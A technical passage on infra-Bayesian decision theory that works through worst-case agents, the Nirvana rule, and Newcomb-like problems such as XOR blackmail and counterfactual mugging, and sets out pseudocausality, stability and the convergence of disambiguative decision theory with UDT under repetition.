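If the agent two-boxes and Omega predicted two-boxing, the agent gets $1,000 and the loss is 1. If Omega predicted one-boxing, that branch is removed and the loss is 0. The adversary therefore chooses the prediction of two-boxing, which makes the worst-case loss of two-boxing 1. The agent one-boxes because the worst-case loss is lower.

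The adversary is indifferent against a one-boxer because the million is the best outcome on Gelb's scale, so it has a loss of 0, the same as a contradiction. Giving the loss of 0 to $1,001,000 instead, the amount a two-boxer would get from a full box, breaks the tie. The million then has a loss of $1,000 / $1,001,000, or about 0.001, while a contradiction still has a loss of 0. The adversary now strictly prefers to predict one-boxing, and the agent still one-boxes.

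### XOR blackmail

The letter about termites is a version of a problem called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". In Gelb's version, a house has a 1% chance of an infestation that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

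- There are no termites, and the owner will pay.
- There are termites, and the owner won't pay.

An owner whose policy is to pay therefore gets the letter when there are no termites, which has probability 0.99. An owner whose policy is to refuse gets it when there are termites, which has probability 0.01. Losses are in millions of dollars, so losing $1,000 counts as 0.001 and losing $1,000,000 as 1.

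| Policy | Blackmailer expects payment | Blackmailer expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

If an owner would pay but the blackmailer expects refusal, the letter arrives only if there are termites. Paying then contradicts the prediction, so the 0.01 probability of this case disappears. In the remaining 0.99 there are no termites and no letter, so the loss is 0. The adversary does better by predicting payment, which gives the owner a loss of 0.01099.

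If the owner refuses when the blackmailer expects payment, the letter arrives whenever there are no termites, and refusing removes that 0.99 of the probability. The remaining 0.01 is the case with termites and no letter, where the loss is 1. The expected loss is 0.01, the same as under an accurate prediction, so the adversary is indifferent between the two predictions. The worst-case expected loss is 0.01 for refusing and 0.01099 for paying, so the owner refuses. In money, these losses are $10,000 and $10,990.

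### Counterfactual mugging

Winning $10,000 has a loss of 0 and paying $100 has a loss of 1. Getting nothing is $10,000 worse than winning, and the full range is $10,100, so its loss is 10,000 / 10,100, or about 0.990.

| Policy | Omega expects payment | Omega expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse when asked | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

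The adversary predicts correctly against both policies, and the agent chooses to pay. Against an agent that pays, a correct prediction raises the expected loss only slightly. If Omega expects refusal, the agent misses the prize on tails but contradicts the prediction on heads, and the expected loss is 0.495 instead of 0.5. The gap between the two policies is about 0.490, or $4,950 on this scale, which is the advantage that UDT gives to paying.

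The contradiction rule changes the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, but not in XOR blackmail. Suppose the adversary in XOR blackmail could mispredict without penalty. If it predicted refusal and the owner paid, the owner would lose $1,001,000 with probability 0.01, or $10,010 on average. An accurate prediction of payment would raise the average loss to $10,990, so the adversary would still predict payment. An owner who refused would still lose only $10,000 on average in the worst case, so refusing would remain the better choice.

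In all three problems, the worst-case loss of each policy equals its expected loss in the original problem, so the worst-case agent ranks the policies as UDT does. In general, a policy's worst-case loss is never lower than its expected loss, because the adversary can always choose an accurate prediction. It is higher only if some wrong prediction causes a greater loss than the accurate one, even after the contradictory branches are removed.

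### Is Nirvana an arbitrary device?

Appel showed that an infinite reward for proving a predictor wrong arises from translating between two kinds of hypothesis, without anyone adding it. Appel had earlier regarded the reward as a hack, since it looks invented to produce the desired answers.

A third-person hypothesis describes complete histories of the world, including what the agent does, and does not allow the agent to intervene. A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's policy as an input and returns the histories that might follow. One converts a third-person hypothesis into a first-person one by updating on the agent acting as the policy π prescribes.

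In infra-Bayesianism, an update requires a value for the histories it excludes. When an agent updates on a coin toss, it uses the utility its plan would have achieved had the coin landed the other way. When it updates on its own policy, its plan gives no such value, because the agent behaves differently in the excluded histories. The simplest values to use instead are 0, the worst possible utility, and 1, the best.

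Suppose a hypothesis contains two distributions, one that gives the agent's policy a probability of 0.2 and one that gives it 0.8. The policy would earn 0.5 on average under each.

| Value of the excluded histories | Distribution that gives the policy 0.2 | Distribution that gives the policy 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

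If the excluded histories are worth 0, the worst case comes from the distribution that gave the policy a low probability, so the agent would judge each policy by the distribution that fits it least. If they are worth 1, the worst case comes from the distribution that fits the policy better, so 1 is the sensible choice. But this means that any history in which the agent was going to act differently now has the best possible value, which is the Nirvana rule.

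The same translation gives Gelb's figures for counterfactual mugging. In a third-person hypothesis where Omega expects refusal, half the probability is on "heads, and the agent refuses" and half is on "tails, and the agent gets nothing". Updating on a policy of paying excludes the first half, which then contributes a loss of 0. The second half contributes a loss of 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495.

The form of Nirvana depends on the range of utility. A contradiction corresponds to an empty set of possibilities, and by convention the minimum over an empty set is the highest value available. That value is infinite if utility has no upper limit, as in the 2020 version, and 1 if utility is capped at 1.

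This is a good answer to the objection that Nirvana exists only to solve Newcomb's problem, because the reason for choosing 1 has nothing to do with predictors. But 1 is still a choice, and Gilboa and Schmeidler made the same choice when they set the excluded branch to the best possible prize. In the urn, that choice gave the wrong bet when yellow paid nothing. The agent there had a real payoff on the excluded branch, which the rule left out. An agent that updates on its own policy has no such payoff.

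In a mirror version, the agent judges each policy by its best case, and a misprediction is infinitely bad. A wrong prediction can then never be the best case, so the agent again considers only accurate ones. In Newcomb's problem, the best case is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. The two changes have to go together, because if mispredictions were infinitely bad and the agent still judged by the worst case, every policy would be infinitely bad and the agent would have no reason to prefer one.

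The mirror version, which assumes the best case, shows that the treatment of predictors doesn't by itself require pessimism. Kosoy keeps the worst case because it gives a learning agent guarantees that best-case reasoning doesn't.

### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

In Newcomb's problem, the worst-case agent behaves just like an EDT agent that is certain Omega predicts correctly. Both compare one-boxing when the opaque box is full with two-boxing when it is empty. Nirvana may therefore seem to be only a roundabout way of giving mispredictions a probability of zero.

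Counterfactual mugging separates the two, because an EDT agent refuses to pay once the coin has landed heads. The worst-case agent updates on heads too, but its offsets preserve the expected loss from tails, which is 0 if Omega expected payment and 0.495 if Omega expected refusal. Adding the loss on heads gives the following totals:

| Action after heads | Omega expected payment | Omega expected refusal | Worst case |
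|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.495 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

These are the totals from before the toss, so the agent still pays. The theories also disagree about XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent that has received the letter pays and the worst-case agent refuses.

This reply works against ordinary EDT, but updateless EDT also pays Omega and ignores the blackmailer, so these examples don't distinguish it from the worst-case agent. A problem about cosmic rays does distinguish them. An agent can go left for a utility of 0.4 or right for 0.5. Cosmic rays occasionally reverse its decision and damage it, which leaves it with 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only if cosmic rays struck. An EDT agent therefore treats going right as evidence of damage and goes left, which confirms its belief.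 Being updateless doesn't help, because there is nothing to observe.

What the worst-case agent does depends on which distributions its hypothesis contains. Here Nirvana is worth 1:

| Distributions in the hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the EDT agent's: left with probability 0.999, thrown right by rays with probability 0.001 | 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006 | 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999 |
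| That one, and its mirror image: right with probability 0.999, thrown left by rays with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 |
| One where the agent certainly goes left unharmed, and one where it certainly goes right because rays struck | 0.4 | 0 |

With a single distribution, the agent goes right for a bad reason. Going right is so unlikely that it would almost certainly contradict the hypothesis, and contradictions are worth 1. The agent would take any other improbable action for the same reason, however disastrous. Adding the mirror image removes this incentive, because going right is now likely under one of the distributions, which also describes what usually follows. The agent then goes right to get the 0.5. In the last row, going right does cause the cosmic rays, and the agent correctly goes left.

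With an infinite Nirvana, the agent couldn't choose in the middle row. Both distributions leave some chance that the agent will do the opposite of what it decides, so both directions would be infinitely good. This is a reason to prefer the finite version, even though it covers fewer problems.

The example also shows why the construction begins with a list of every policy. An EDT agent needs a probability for each of its own actions, and its judgement of an action it considers unlikely depends on the odd circumstances in which it expects to take that action. The worst-case agent assigns no probabilities to its own policies. For each policy, its hypothesis includes a world where the predictor expects that policy, and the agent judges the policy mainly by what happens in that world.

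## In which problems does the worst-case description lose the updateless answer?

The contradiction rule deters the adversary from mispredicting an agent only if the agent can reach a situation where it acts against the prediction. The agent always reaches such a situation in Newcomb's problem, and it reaches one in counterfactual mugging whenever the coin lands heads. But if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a false prediction can keep the agent from reaching the only situation where it would act against that prediction.

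This problem has two versions. In both, Omega predicts perfectly, one box holds $1,000, and before choosing, the agent sees whether the other box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. A policy specifies what to do if that box is empty and what to do if it is full, so there are four policies.

### Omega considers what the agent would do with an empty box

In this version, Omega leaves the second box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. Each row below is a policy, and each column is a policy Omega might expect. A contradiction counts as at least as good as any real outcome.

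| Agent's policy | Expects: always one-box | Expects: one-box only if empty | Expects: one-box only if full | Expects: always two-box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if empty | contradiction | $1,001,000 | contradiction | contradiction | $1,001,000 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 | contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
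| Always two-box | contradiction | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The diagonal shows what each policy earns when Omega predicts it correctly, and UDT compares these values. Each policy's worst case equals its diagonal entry, so the worst-case agent agrees with UDT that the best policy is to one-box only if the box is empty.

Under this policy the agent never sees an empty box, so it never has to carry out the odd-looking part, which is to leave $1,000 behind and get nothing. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, Omega cannot show an empty box to an agent that would respond by one-boxing, because that would falsify Omega's prediction. The agent therefore finds the million, and it takes the $1,000 as well, since Omega fills the box regardless of what the agent would do with a full one.

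### Omega considers what the agent would do with a full box

Now suppose that Omega fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full.

| Agent's policy | Expects: always one-box | Expects: one-box only if empty | Expects: one-box only if full | Expects: always two-box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | contradiction | $0 |
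| One-box only if empty | contradiction | $0 | contradiction | contradiction | $0 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 | contradiction | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always two-box | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Both policies that one-box on a full box earn $1,000,000 on the diagonal, where the prediction matches the policy, but their worst cases are far lower. Suppose the agent one-boxes only if the box is full. The adversary predicts that the agent will always two-box, so Omega leaves the box empty and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. The agent would refute the prediction by one-boxing on a full box, but it never sees one. A larger Nirvana reward wouldn't help, because the agent has no chance of reaching it.

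The worst-case agent is therefore indifferent between a policy that earns $1,000,000 from an accurate Omega and one that earns $1,000. Kosoy notes that in some variants it strictly prefers the wrong policy. In one, the agent must take both boxes unless it pays $1 beforehand for permission to take only one. If it pays and Omega wrongly expects it to two-box anyway, it ends up with $999. If it doesn't pay, it is sure of $1,000. The worst-case agent therefore doesn't pay, although paying and then one-boxing would earn $999,999 from an accurate Omega.

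In both versions, the agent can influence which situation arises by being willing to give up $1,000 in it. Perfect predictors cause no trouble when the sacrifice makes a bad situation impossible, as Appel and Kosoy observed in 2020, but they do when it makes a good situation possible, because a false prediction then keeps the agent out of that situation.

Threats and gifts show the same difference. Suppose the researcher with the $150 million virus predicts perfectly and attacks only programs that will pay the $100 million. A program that would refuse is safe in the worst case. If the researcher expects it to refuse, there is no attack, and if the researcher expects it to pay, refusing contradicts the prediction. Paying costs $100 million, so the worst-case agent refuses, as UDT recommends. Now suppose the researcher instead gives $150 million to any program that will hand back $100 million.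 Handing it back nets $50 million if the researcher predicts correctly. But a researcher who wrongly expects the program to keep everything gives it nothing, so the program never gets to show that the prediction was wrong. Both policies then have a worst case of $0, so the worst-case agent has no reason to commit to handing back the $100 million.

### Pseudocausal and stable problems

In 2025 Kosoy restated the worst-case decision rule under the name disambiguative decision theory (DDT) and defined two conditions that separate these cases. Let ν_π be the distribution over complete histories when the agent follows π and Omega predicts it correctly. Its support, supp(ν_π), is the set of histories with positive probability. Let C_π be the set of histories in which every action is the one π prescribes, whatever the observations.

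If supp(ν_π) ⊆ C_σ, an agent that follows σ will never contradict a prediction of π, because everything that can happen under that prediction is consistent with σ. The inclusion therefore picks out the mispredictions that the agent cannot refute. The two conditions limit the harm these can do:

- A problem is **pseudocausal** if, for all policies π and σ, supp(ν_π) ⊆ C_σ implies ν_σ = ν_π.
- A problem is **stable** if there is a best policy π* such that, for every policy π, supp(ν_π) ⊆ C_π* implies that π is also a best policy.

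In a pseudocausal problem, what the agent would do in situations of probability zero has no effect on what happens. Stability allows such effects, as long as no irrefutable misprediction leaves an agent that follows π* worse off.

If Nirvana is infinitely good, the adversary uses only predictions that the agent cannot refute. In a pseudocausal problem, these predictions lead to the same distribution as the accurate one, so each policy's worst case is its true value. In a stable problem, π* keeps its full value in the worst case, and an inferior policy's worst case is no better than its true value, because the adversary can always predict accurately. The agent therefore chooses a best policy in both kinds of problem.

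The empty-box version is not pseudocausal. An agent that always one-boxes finds a full box and one-boxes. The policy "one-box only if full" prescribes the same action for a full box, but an agent with that policy finds an empty box, because it would two-box if the box were empty. The problem is still stable. Its only best policy is to one-box only if the box is empty, and each of the other three policies leads to a history in which the agent does something the best policy does not prescribe.

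The full-box version has two best policies, and neither satisfies the condition for stability:

- An agent that always two-boxes finds an empty box and takes both. This is consistent with one-boxing only if the box is full, but earns only $1,000.
- An agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty finds an empty box and leaves with nothing. This is consistent with always one-boxing.

Kosoy also defines a stricter condition: a problem is formally causal if any two policies π and σ give the same probability to every history consistent with both (every history in C_π ∩ C_σ). In such problems, DDT agrees with UDT even in a single play. The branches that remain after a misprediction have the same probabilities as under the accurate prediction, so removing the others can only reduce the agent's loss.

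| Problem | Formally causal | Pseudocausal | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | yes | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | no | yes | yes |
| XOR blackmail | no | yes | yes |
| Virus threat with a perfect predictor | no | no | yes |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box version | no | no | yes |
| Transparent boxes, full-box version | no | no | no |

Newcomb's original problem is formally causal for the trivial reason that no history is consistent with both one-boxing and two-boxing. Counterfactual mugging isn't formally causal, because after tails the agent does nothing under either policy, yet it gets $10,000 under one and nothing under the other. It is pseudocausal, because Omega asks for the money half the time under either policy, so the agent always has some chance of refuting a false prediction. XOR blackmail is pseudocausal too, because the letter has some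 chance of arriving whichever policy the owner follows.

Readers of the original posts should know that Gelb uses "pseudocausality" for the condition that Kosoy calls stability. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy used a third name, "effective pseudo-causality", for problems like the empty-box version, and described the condition as one of fairness to the agent. Kosoy's 2025 post also states that every stable problem is pseudocausal and that the converse is false. The definitions give the reverse:

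1. Let π* be a best policy in a pseudocausal problem. If supp(ν_π) ⊆ C_π*, then ν_π* = ν_π, so π is equally good and the problem is stable.
2. The empty-box version is stable but not pseudocausal, so a stable problem need not be pseudocausal.

The sentence is almost certainly a slip, because Kosoy introduces stability as the weaker condition and classifies the empty-box version the same way as the table above.

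### A pseudocausal problem where the agent still errs

When a contradiction is only as good as the best real outcome, neither pseudocausality nor stability guarantees agreement with UDT in a single play. We can check this with one of Kosoy's examples, in which Omega tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button after the other result, and nothing otherwise.

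The problem is pseudocausal because the agent acts after either result, so any two policies differ in what the agent does at least half the time. UDT recommends always pressing A, or always pressing B, for $4. Suppose the agent always presses A, but Omega expects it to press A after heads and B after tails. After heads, the agent acts as expected and gets nothing. After tails, it contradicts the prediction, and this counts as $4, so the average is $2. Always pressing C is worth at least $3 whatever Omega expects, so the worst-case agent presses C.

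With an infinite Nirvana reward, the agent would press A or B, because a 50% chance of refuting Omega would be infinitely valuable. For a finite reward, Appel later used a stricter version of pseudocausality, under which an agent must do at least as well when mispredicted as when predicted correctly. The button problem fails this test, because being mispredicted is worth $2 and being predicted correctly is worth $4. Kosoy proved that in stable problems the disagreement disappears once the agent plays often enough.

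### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy had already drawn a similar distinction between hypotheses in 2020. Their hypotheses assign each policy a set of distributions over histories, and fall into three classes:

- In a **causal** hypothesis, the sets come from letting each policy interact with the same collection of environments, which receive the agent's actions but never its policy.
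- In a **pseudocausal** hypothesis, if a distribution is possible under π and everything that can happen in it is consistent with σ, then it is also possible under σ.
- An **acausal** hypothesis need not satisfy either condition, so outcomes can depend on the policy in other ways.

If each set has only one member, the pseudocausal condition matches Kosoy's later definition for problems. Appel and Kosoy proved that adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into an equivalent causal one, and that removing Nirvana recovers the original. This is why a learning algorithm designed for ordinary environments can represent counterfactual mugging.

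The full-box version can't be translated in this way. An agent that always two-boxes can find the box empty and take both. That history is also consistent with the policy of one-boxing when the box is full and two-boxing when it is empty, so the pseudocausal condition requires the history to be possible under that policy too. But this history is the misprediction that reduced the policy's worst case from $1,000,000 to $1,000.

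Appel later explained the three classes by what a complete state of the world has to include. For a causal hypothesis, the state only has to specify how the world responds to each action. For a pseudocausal hypothesis, the state is a destiny, a complete history that is going to happen, and acting against it produces a contradiction. For an acausal hypothesis, the state has to include the agent's policy as well as the destiny. If the state omits the policy, nothing ties Omega's prediction to that policy, so Omega can mispredict.

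The agent can therefore recover the updateless answer by using the acausal hypothesis directly, but it then no longer has environments it can test by acting. Appel and Kosoy also proposed two repairs that keep the environments.

### Random actions that Omega anticipates

The first repair gives every false prediction some chance of being exposed. The agent forms an intention, but with a small probability, say 1%, a randomiser makes it do the opposite. Omega knows what the randomiser will do, and fills the box if it expects the agent to end up one-boxing on seeing a full box. The agent reaches Nirvana if its intention on seeing the box differs from the one Omega expected.

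Suppose the agent intends to one-box only if the box is full, and Omega wrongly expects it to intend to two-box whether the box is full or empty. In 99% of games, the box is empty and the agent takes both, as Omega expected. In the other 1%, Omega expects the randomiser to turn two-boxing into one-boxing, so it fills the box. The agent sees the million and intends to one-box. That intention refutes Omega's prediction, even though the randomiser then makes the agent take both boxes.

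With an infinite Nirvana, the adversary must now predict correctly. An agent that intends to one-box on a full box averages at least 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while one that intends to two-box averages at most 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. The agent therefore chooses to one-box, as it should.

The agent gives up about $10,000 on average because the randomiser sometimes spoils its plan. Making the randomiser rarer reduces this cost, but a finite Nirvana must then be worth more. The misprediction above gives the agent $990 plus 1% of Nirvana's value, so Nirvana must be worth about $99 million before the adversary stops choosing that misprediction. If the randomiser acts only once in a thousand games, Nirvana must be worth about $998 million. Adding the randomiser also changes the problem, since the original Omega faces an agent that does what it intends. In a problem like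 Demski's Troll Bridge, where the troll punishes random actions, adding them could lose the agent much more.

### Outcomes that are possible with probability zero

The other repair changes the mathematics of probability instead of the agent's behaviour. Suppose that when Omega expects two-boxing, it fills the box by mistake with probability δ. An agent that one-boxes on a full box then has a chance δ of refuting a false prediction. If Nirvana is infinitely good, the misprediction is infinitely good for the agent at any positive δ, however small, but worth only $1,000 at δ = 0.

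This jump matters because infra-Bayesianism uses closed sets of environments. Even if the agent knows that δ is positive, closing the set adds the limit δ = 0, and the adversary picks it.

Appel and Kosoy replaced measures with surmeasures. A surmeasure is a measure plus a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. Histories with positive probability must be labelled possible, while those with probability zero can have either label. They treated a possible history with probability zero as having an infinitesimal probability, written 0⁺. They also defined distance so that two surmeasures with different labels for an early history are never close. As δ shrinks, the environments therefore approach one in which a full box has probability 0⁺, rather than one in which it is impossible.

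In the full-box version, a false prediction of two-boxing now leads to an empty box with probability 1 and a full box with probability 0⁺. That prediction gives an agent that would one-box on a full box an infinitesimal chance of an infinite reward. The adversary treats this chance as infinitely good for the agent and avoids the false prediction, so the policy's worst case is again $1,000,000. Appel and Kosoy proved that surmeasures let us translate any acausal hypothesis into a set of environments and back, so this repair recovers the updateless answer wherever their acausal theory applies.

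Surmeasures work only with an infinite Nirvana, because an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward adds nothing. They therefore can't be combined with Gelb's version. They also make the agent's choice depend on differences that experience can't reveal. Over a few thousand games, a box that Omega fills by mistake once in a trillion games looks the same as one it never fills by mistake, yet the agent values the two very differently. Kosoy later studied an idealised form of DDT, related to surmeasures, that gives a best policy in every stable problem without repetition. Kosoy thinks this form is incompatible with learning, because its choices can jump when a probability rises from zero to a tiny value.

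### Predictors that look infinitely far ahead

Even acausal hypotheses do not cover every predictor, because they too must meet Appel and Kosoy's continuity condition. It requires that policies that are close together lead to nearly the same sets of outcomes. The distance between two policies is γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1 and t is the first step at which they differ, so changing a policy only in the very distant future must leave the set of outcomes nearly the same.

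An agent that one-boxes for n rounds and two-boxes from then on shows why this excludes the Omega that requires one-boxing forever. If γ = 0.9 and n = 100, the agent's distance from one that always one-boxes is about 0.00002, and that distance shrinks towards zero as n grows. But however large n is, this Omega leaves the first box empty for the agent that eventually two-boxes and fills it for the agent that always one-boxes. An Omega that looks only 100 rounds ahead treats the two agents alike in the first round if n is at least 100.

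Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose Omega makes a single payment at the start. An agent that will first two-box in round n receives $1,000,000 × (1 − 1/n), and one that never two-boxes receives nothing. Waiting until round 2 earns $500,000, and waiting until round 100 earns $990,000. Waiting one more round always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is best. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists.

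The condition also excludes problems that do have a best policy. If Omega fills the box only for agents that one-box forever, then one-boxing forever earns $1,000,000 a round, and UDT recommends it. The agent can also refute every false prediction here, by one-boxing in the round where Omega expects it to start two-boxing. But the adversary can choose a very late round. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by 1% a round, and Omega expects it to start two-boxing after 1,000 rounds. The box stays empty until then, and later rounds carry only about 0.004% of the total weight. Even if Nirvana paid $1,001,000 in each of them, an agent that always one-boxes would average about $43 a round. Always two-boxing guarantees $1,000 a round, so the worst-case agent two-boxes.

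## Does repeating the problem bring the two theories together?

In the button problem, UDT recommends always pressing A for $4. A worst-case agent that plays once presses C for a guaranteed $3, because the adversary can predict that the agent would press different buttons after heads and tails. The agent has an even chance of refuting this prediction, and over many plays the adversary must take that risk in every round it wants to spoil, rather than just once.

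A learning agent needs many plays in any case. In *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the series that includes Gelb's work on predictors, the agent faces each Newcomb-like problem repeatedly. Kosoy's 2025 comparison of decision theories also depends on repetition.

### Disambiguative decision theory

Disambiguative decision theory (DDT) starts from complete histories, which record what the agent does as well as what happens to it. As before, C_π is the set of histories consistent with the policy π, and L(h) is the loss of the history h, between 0 and 1. The agent's belief is a supracontribution Θ over histories. To judge a policy, the agent ignores every history outside C_π and takes the worst case over the rest:

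V(π) = max Σ θ(h) · L(h), with the sum over all h in C_π and the maximum over all θ in Θ.

It chooses the policy with the lowest V(π). The name comes from the restriction to C_π, which removes the ambiguity in the belief Θ about what the agent will do.

Kosoy's benchmark is FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In Kosoy's formal version, an FDT agent is given a distribution ν_π for each policy π, and it picks the policy whose expected loss under ν_π is lowest. This version compares whole policies by the prior, so it does the same calculation as UDT1.1. Such a problem becomes a DDT problem if one takes Θ to be the smallest supracontribution that contains every ν_π.

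This translation keeps all the distributions but drops the labels that match them to policies. An FDT agent knows that ν_π would follow from π, while a DDT agent knows only that ν_π is possible. When the DDT agent evaluates another policy σ, it can rule out ν_π only to the extent that ν_π includes actions σ doesn't prescribe. If there are no such actions, it must consider ν_π in full.

FDT takes the distributions and their labels as given, whereas DDT needs only Θ, which an agent could in principle learn. The translation requires only the FDT problem. Translating the problem for an EDT agent also requires the agent's beliefs about its own policy, and a CDT agent needs a causal model as well.

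In formally causal problems, DDT agrees with FDT without repetition. EDT also agrees with FDT if the problem can be written as a sequence of decision points. CDT agrees with FDT if its causal model makes the outcome depend only on the policy under consideration, not on the policy the agent actually has. Newcomb's problem is formally causal, but the usual causal model violates this condition, so a CDT agent still takes both boxes.

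The absent-minded driver is a formally causal problem that can't be laid out as a sequence. A driver passes two identical exits and can't remember, at either one, whether it is the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Always leaving earns 0 and always driving on earns 1, but tossing a coin at each exit earns 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 on average. DDT and FDT both recommend tossing the coin, while Kosoy's version of EDT is undefined here.

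### What changes when the agent plays again

Kosoy repeats a problem n times by letting the agent choose its policy for each round based on the earlier rounds, then averaging the loss over all rounds. The adversary makes a new prediction in every round. Omega's prediction in each round concerns only what the agent would do in that round, so Omega doesn't respond to the agent's reputation.

However, a contradiction in any round removes the whole history, including the losses from rounds already played. If a false prediction has an even chance of surviving, two both survive with probability 1/4, and ten all survive with probability about 1/1,000. The adversary can therefore spoil many rounds only in histories with very little remaining probability.

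DDT and FDT agree on every stable problem once it is repeated for enough rounds (Kosoy's Theorem 4). Kosoy doesn't think the need for repetition is a terrible drawback, since learning requires some anyway, and expects problems that are close to unstable to need more rounds. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full outcome of each round before the next, but Kosoy believes the result still holds if the agent sees only part of the outcome.

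### Pressing the same button

The button problem needs very few rounds. Let the loss be (4 − payoff) / 4, so that $4 has a loss of 0, $3 a loss of 0.25 and $0 a loss of 1. Always pressing C has an average loss of 0.25 for any number of rounds.

Suppose the agent always presses A. When the prediction is accurate, it loses nothing. When Omega wrongly expects B on one side of the coin, there is a 50% chance that the agent acts as expected and loses 1, and a 50% chance of a contradiction. With m false predictions in n rounds, the worst mean loss is therefore

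(1/2)ᵐ × m/n.

One false prediction gives 0.5/n, and so do two. Three give only 0.375/n, and further ones give less still.

| Rounds | Always press A | Always press C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The worst-case agent prefers C when there is one round, is indifferent between A and C when there are two, and prefers A when there are three. Over three rounds, always pressing A guarantees an average of $3.33 per round, still counting a contradiction as $4. Mixing the buttons doesn't help. If the agent presses C in one round and A in the other two, the adversary can leave the first round alone and mispredict once afterwards, for a total loss of 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625, compared with a worst-case total of 0.5 for always pressing A.

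The choices of CDT and EDT agents in this problem depend on what they expect themselves to do. After seeing heads, they press A only if they are more than 75% sure that they would have pressed A after tails. An agent that expects to press C will therefore press C, confirming its expectation.

Kosoy thinks a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma may be more striking. Omega tosses a coin, and the agent plays against itself as it would have acted if the coin had landed the other way. The payoffs are the same as against the twin (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). CDT and EDT agents always defect, because once the coin has landed, defecting brings 1 more whatever they would have done after the other result.

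With the loss defined as (3 − payoff) / 3, the worst cases are as follows:

| Policy | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Cooperate only after heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A worst-case agent that plays once is indifferent between the first two policies. Over two rounds it always cooperates, as UDT recommends. If the predictions are accurate, an agent that cooperates loses a total of 2/3. One false prediction raises that loss to 4/3 but halves its probability, so the adversary gains nothing from it.

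### Why the adversary runs out of probability

Gelb proves a similar theorem for losses that the agent discounts over time. The total loss is (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏLₖ, where Lₖ is the loss in episode k, counting from 0, and γ is the discount factor. Let L* be the expected loss of the best policy in a single episode when Omega predicts accurately. If the problem is stable, the lowest worst-case loss that any policy can achieve approaches L* as γ approaches 1. The proof compares what a false prediction gains for the adversary with what it costs:

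1. The adversary can always predict accurately, so no policy has a worst-case loss below L*.
2. Let the agent follow π*, the best policy that the definition of stability provides, in every episode. Call a prediction harmful if it gives π* a loss above L*, after the contradictory branches have been removed.
3. Every harmful prediction runs some risk of a contradiction. If it ran none, everything that could happen under it would be consistent with π*. Stability would then make the predicted policy a best policy too, and the loss would be exactly L*.
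4. There are finitely many policies to predict, so one of the harmful predictions has the highest chance of surviving. Call this chance α. It is below 1, and m harmful predictions survive together with probability at most αᵐ.
5. No loss exceeds 1, so the expected total loss is at most αᵐ. It is also at most 1 − γᵐ + γᵐL*, the loss if the harmful episodes came first and each cost the maximum.
6. If the adversary makes many harmful predictions, the first bound is close to 0. If it makes only a few, the second is close to L* when γ is close to 1. It therefore cannot keep the loss much above L*.

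In the button problem, α is 1/2 and L* is 0. With γ = 0.999, the smaller of the two bounds is highest at m = 7, where it is about 0.007. The true worst case for always pressing A is about 0.0005, so the bound is loose but still far below the 0.25 the agent would lose by pressing C.

The same reasoning shows how fast the gap closes when the agent averages over n rounds. The first harmful prediction can add at most 1/n to the average loss. The second can add at most α/n, because at most a fraction α of the probability is left by then, and so on. The total excess over L* is therefore at most

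(1 + α + α² + …) / n = 1 / (n(1 − α)).

This holds even if the adversary uses the outcomes of earlier rounds to decide when to mispredict. The guarantee depends on 1 − α, the smallest chance that the agent refutes a harmful prediction. If that chance is 1/2, the excess is at most 0.02 after 100 rounds. If it is 1/1000, the agent needs 50,000 rounds for the same guarantee.

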